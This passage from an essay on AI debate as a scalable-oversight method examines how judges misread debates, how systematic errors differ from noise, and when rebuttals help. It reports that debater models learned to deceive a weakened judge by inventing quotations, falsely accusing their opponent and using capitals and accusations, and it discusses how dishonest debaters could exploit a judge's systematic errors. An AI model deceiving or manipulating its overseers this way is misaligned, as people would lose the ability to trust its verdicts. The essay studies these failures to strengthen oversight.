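The judge matters most for the second step. Buhl and colleagues assume that random errors will "wash out" during training and that only systematic errors need a limit. Because people can't judge every debate, a model would simulate their verdicts. The developer therefore has to show that people's judgments are close enough to the truth, and that the model's are close enough to people's.

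A developer could run trial debates on questions with known answers to look for systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues point out that the results may not carry over to other questions, and that nobody knows how low the error has to be. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines, and they expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts.

An estimate of how often a judge misreads debates depends as much on which trial debates are used as on how many. A judge might misread one debate in a hundred when the debaters are untrained, and many more after they have spent months learning to win. A limit on the misreading rate is useful only if it holds for the speeches that trained debaters produce.

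The safety case also requires each research paper written by the system to pass several debates, conducted by another version of the model, before anyone uses it. Suppose a single debate wrongly approves a false paper 20% of the time. If the errors were independent, the paper would pass five debates only 0.03% of the time. If the errors came from a passage that the judge misreads in every debate, the paper would still pass all five 20% of the time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws the same distinction between noise in people's answers, which a process can overcome by asking often enough, and systematic errors, which require separate protection.

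The safety case uses recursive debate, in which the debaters divide a question into smaller claims and the judge rules only on the last one they reach. This could prevent some misreadings, because the judge would not have to follow a long exchange or work out how a claim affects the main question. The judge could still misunderstand a negation or an ambiguous word in that last claim. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater might use one term with different meanings in different claims, and a judge who sees only one claim could not notice the change.

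In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata are less optimistic about the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Their argument assumes that the jurors don't share the same errors. They also predict that a jury with a common bias will keep the majority's mistake, and Carro and colleagues found this in panels made up of copies of one model.

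Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that judges withstand the worst claims a debater could find, not only typical ones. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study defended fixed statements, so the study doesn't test this.

### When an opponent can correct a misreading

Supporters of debate can reply that the debaters can correct misreadings. If a judge takes Nora's quotation of Karl for her own opinion, Nora can say in her next turn, "Those were his words, and I was disagreeing with them." One debater's gain is the other's loss, so any misreading that changes the balance gives one of them a reason to object. When a person defends an answer alone, there is no opponent to correct misreadings that favor that person.

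This reply holds only if the debater has another turn, since nobody can correct a misreading of the final speech. The debater also has to notice the misreading, which is difficult when the judge stays silent until the verdict. A developer could have the judge write down after each speech which answer it thinks the speech supports, and show these notes to both debaters. During training, however, the notes would also help a debater learn what confuses the judge.

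The judge must then understand the correction and believe it. A correction is itself a reply about a reply, so a judge that lost track of the exchange may misread it as well. It can also be false. Karl could claim that Nora had conceded a point when she had only quoted it. Suppose the judge initially misreads a share *e* of debates, corrections repair a share *c* of those, and false corrections mislead the judge in a share *f* of the debates it had read properly. The share it misreads in the end is

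remaining misreadings = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If *e* is 5% and *c* is 80% (these figures are also illustrative), corrections help only when *f* is below about 4.2%. If *e* is 30% and *c* is still 80%, they help when *f* is below about 34%. Allowing corrections is therefore most useful with a judge that misreads often, as long as the judge can still tell true corrections from false ones.

The DeepMind experiment gives some evidence for both possibilities. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could write a rebuttal, the judge's performance held up better, and her accuracy was nearly as high as in debate with the normal judge.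 But Alice also learned to use capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals, so better arguments may not explain the whole improvement. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the researchers found no benefit from a rebuttal.

A judge can also understand a correction and still not accept it. In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument could change a judge's mind about a false statement the judge already believed. A debate follows only one line of argument, and that line may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, correct objections often failed to sway the judge.

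The DeepMind team tested this difficulty more directly by training only Bob, with access to the correct answers. He learned to recognize whether a solution was correct reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely.
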